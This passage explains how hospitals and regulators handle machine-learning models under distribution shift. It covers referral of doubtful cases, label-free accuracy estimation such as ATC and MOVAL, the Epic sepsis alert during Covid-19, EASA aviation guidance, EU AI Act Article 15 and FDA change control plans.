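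If the radiologists can read only 50 of the 1,000 images, the number of errors they catch depends on which 50 they read. Reading 50 at random would catch about five errors, while reading the 50 least confident cases would catch 20. The 50 images with the highest detector scores might come from eight of the tuberculosis patients and 42 other patients. The model would misdiagnose those eight and four of the others, so reading these images would catch 12 errors.

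Splitting the readings between the two lists can catch more errors than using either list alone. If the 35 least confident cases contain 16 errors and the 15 most unusual images contain seven tuberculosis patients, radiologists catch 23 errors with the same 50 readings. The split is best when the next patient on each list is equally likely to be misdiagnosed. If missing tuberculosis does more harm than other errors, the hospital should give more readings to the detector's list. These counts hold only if the radiologists are always right. If they misread 4% of the images, two of the 50 patients still get a wrong diagnosis.

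The hospital also has to decide whether to fix the referral threshold or the number of referrals when conditions change. A threshold that referred 5% of patients at hospital A might refer 20% with a new scanner, or 200 patients when the radiologists can read only 50. The guarantees for learning with rejection don't prevent this. Always referring the 50 most doubtful cases keeps the workload constant but hides the change, because the radiologists see the same number of images while more errors go unreviewed. A hospital that fixes the number of readings should still record how many patients the old threshold would have referred.

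*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model abstains on unfamiliar cases by labeling them "indeterminate", even when they are unfamiliar only because data are missing or wrong. The researchers developed and tested it with data on 515,720 patients from two US healthcare systems.

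### Estimating accuracy without labels

The table above requires knowing which diagnoses are wrong. Hospital B doesn't know this, but it can try to estimate the model's accuracy from unlabelled images.

After a shift, a model's average confidence usually overestimates its accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) as an alternative estimate. Suppose the model is right on 90% of held-out images from hospital A. ATC sets its threshold at the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed, say 0.70. If 82% of hospital B's images exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy there is 82%. The images below the threshold don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as there are equally many of each.

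The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. Garg and colleagues first calibrated the models on source data and used entropy as ATC's measure of confidence. The method in the third column estimates the error rate from how often two separately trained models disagree.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
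| ImageNet, other collections of photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 17 classes of animals, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| 17 classes of animals, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| 26 classes of objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The last two rows cover images that belong to known classes but show kinds absent from training, such as new breeds of dog. A hospital would face a similar shift if it started using a model trained on adults to diagnose children. ATC was still the most accurate method, but an error of 11 to 18 points is too large for deciding whether a diagnostic model is safe to use. ATC would also count wrong answers as correct if 5% of patients had tuberculosis and the model confidently called all of them healthy.

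No method can avoid such failures altogether. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, the source data and the unlabelled target data determine the target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift also determine the correct labels' probabilities for every target input. An earlier example shows why. The classifier flagged 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones at hospital A, where 10% of patients were sick, and it flags 34% of patients at hospital B. At least three explanations fit:

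| What changed | What stayed the same | Error rate at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| More patients are sick | Share flagged among sick and among healthy patients | 18% |
| More patients have suspicious-looking images | Share sick among flagged and among unflagged patients | 24% |
| The scanner makes healthy lungs look suspicious | Prevalence, and share flagged among sick patients | 26% |

More images from hospital B would make the 34% figure more precise but would not show which row is true. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit for prediction sets that must cover every class.

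In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how a wrong assumption about what changed in the data affects estimates of a model's performance. Their model predicts which users will cancel a music streaming subscription. They either changed the mix of users or simulated a data fault that replaced half of the users' activity records with zeros. Importance weighting assumes that the mix of users changed, while a method based on optimal transport, which pairs old and new records, assumes that only the recording changed. The table shows the error in estimating the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancellations caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

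| What really changed | Assume no loss of performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When they relied on the wrong assumption, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues propose to monitor the data pipeline for faults, reproduce those faults in old labelled data, and then account for the change in users.

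The most recent medical work improves the estimates but still needs assumptions. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that calibrates confidence separately for each predicted class and averages several estimates. Over three classification tasks, including skin lesions photographed at seven other institutions, its average error in estimating accuracy was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Its error in estimating sensitivity, the share of each class that the model recognises, was 15.8 points, compared with 19.4. A hospital could therefore have a good estimate of overall accuracy without knowing reliably how many sick patients the model misses.

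Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes of scanner, protocol or site. They warn that it works best if the patient population and labelling rules stay the same, and recommend checking it with a small labelled sample when the shift is severe. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) still describes estimating performance on unlabelled data as an open problem.

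Hospital B could reserve ten of its 50 readings for randomly chosen patients. These would catch only about one error per 1,000 patients, but after 10,000 patients the hospital would have 100 labels from randomly chosen patients. If the model got 85 of them right, the hospital would know the model's accuracy to within about 7 percentage points, whatever had caused the shift.

### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

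In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert made by the software company Epic Systems. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) reports that the system was producing spurious alerts because the pandemic had changed the patient population. Covid-19 also causes fever, so the pandemic changed how strongly fever indicated bacterial sepsis.

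*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the same model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. It compared the three weeks before each system's first Covid-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

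These figures don't show how many alerts were false, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share. Cancellations alone can't explain why total alerts rose, but an influx of severely ill patients could. Even correct alerts would have added to nurses' workload when staff were scarce.

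The three approaches would have helped little here. A certificate covers small changes to one patient's measurements, not the arrival of a new disease. A detector might have accepted many of the new patients, since fever and rapid breathing are common in hospital. If the same measurements now implied a different risk of sepsis, adaptation without labels could not have corrected the model. However, nurses noticed from the number of alerts that something had changed.

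Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up a committee to oversee their models and give staff an easy way to report problems. The committee should record new scanners and software updates, which would alert hospital B even if its detector no longer responds to the scanner. They also suggest first running a model in a new setting without showing its output to clinicians. Hospital B could then compare the model's answers with the radiologists' diagnoses before any patient depends on it.

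Slower changes in the data can also increase errors. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms in the later period than in the earlier one. A model retrained on labelled data from 2008 to 2016 and 1,500 unlabelled recent records missed about as many cases as one retrained on the labelled data alone.

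### Aviation guidance

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. In this guidance, developers have to define in advance an operational design domain, the conditions under which the machine-learning component should work, such as ranges of altitude, light and visibility. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within this domain, in both range and distribution, and alert its users when they don't.

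Checking the range of each input is easy but misses invalid combinations. An airliner may fly at 100 metres or at cruising speed, but it should never do both at once. Recognising such a combination requires an explicit rule or a detector that models the inputs jointly.

EASA's guidance allows, but doesn't require, the use of formal methods (proof techniques that include neural-network verifiers) to show that a trained model is stable. These methods suit the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, better than a camera system, where a verifier can usually check only small changes to individual images.

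Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA published its first detailed proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period ended in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. An accompanying industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is planned for the end of 2026, according to ELISA (2026), a project on open-source software in safety-critical systems.

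*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives little guidance on turning assumptions about a whole system into requirements for its neural network. The same difficulty would arise at hospital B. A doctor would understand the operating condition "works on adult chest X-rays", but engineers would still have to decide which pixel patterns it includes.

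### Legal requirements in the EU and the United States

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 15. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems include AI medical devices that need approval from an independent body.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from its environment, for example through backup plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. If a system keeps learning in use, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, as happens when a wrong "healthy" label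 enters hospital B's stored data.

The article sets no minimum accuracy or certified radius and doesn't prescribe a detector. Its duties don't apply yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus, a later law amending the Act, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. Since a change in the law in 2022, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, provided that it follows the plan. The FDA's final guidance on AI software, first issued in December 2024, asks for three parts:

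- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Retraining the pneumonia classifier for a new scanner could fit such a plan. The protocol could require the manufacturer to test the new version on labelled images, reset the detector's threshold and recompute the certificates before release. Adding tuberculosis to the list of diagnoses would probably need a new application, because the device's intended use has to stay the same.

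The guidance allows plans for automatic updates, including updates that differ between hospitals, but recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. Test-time adaptation fits this recommendation poorly because a method such as Tent changes the model after every batch, without labels or a pause for testing the new version.
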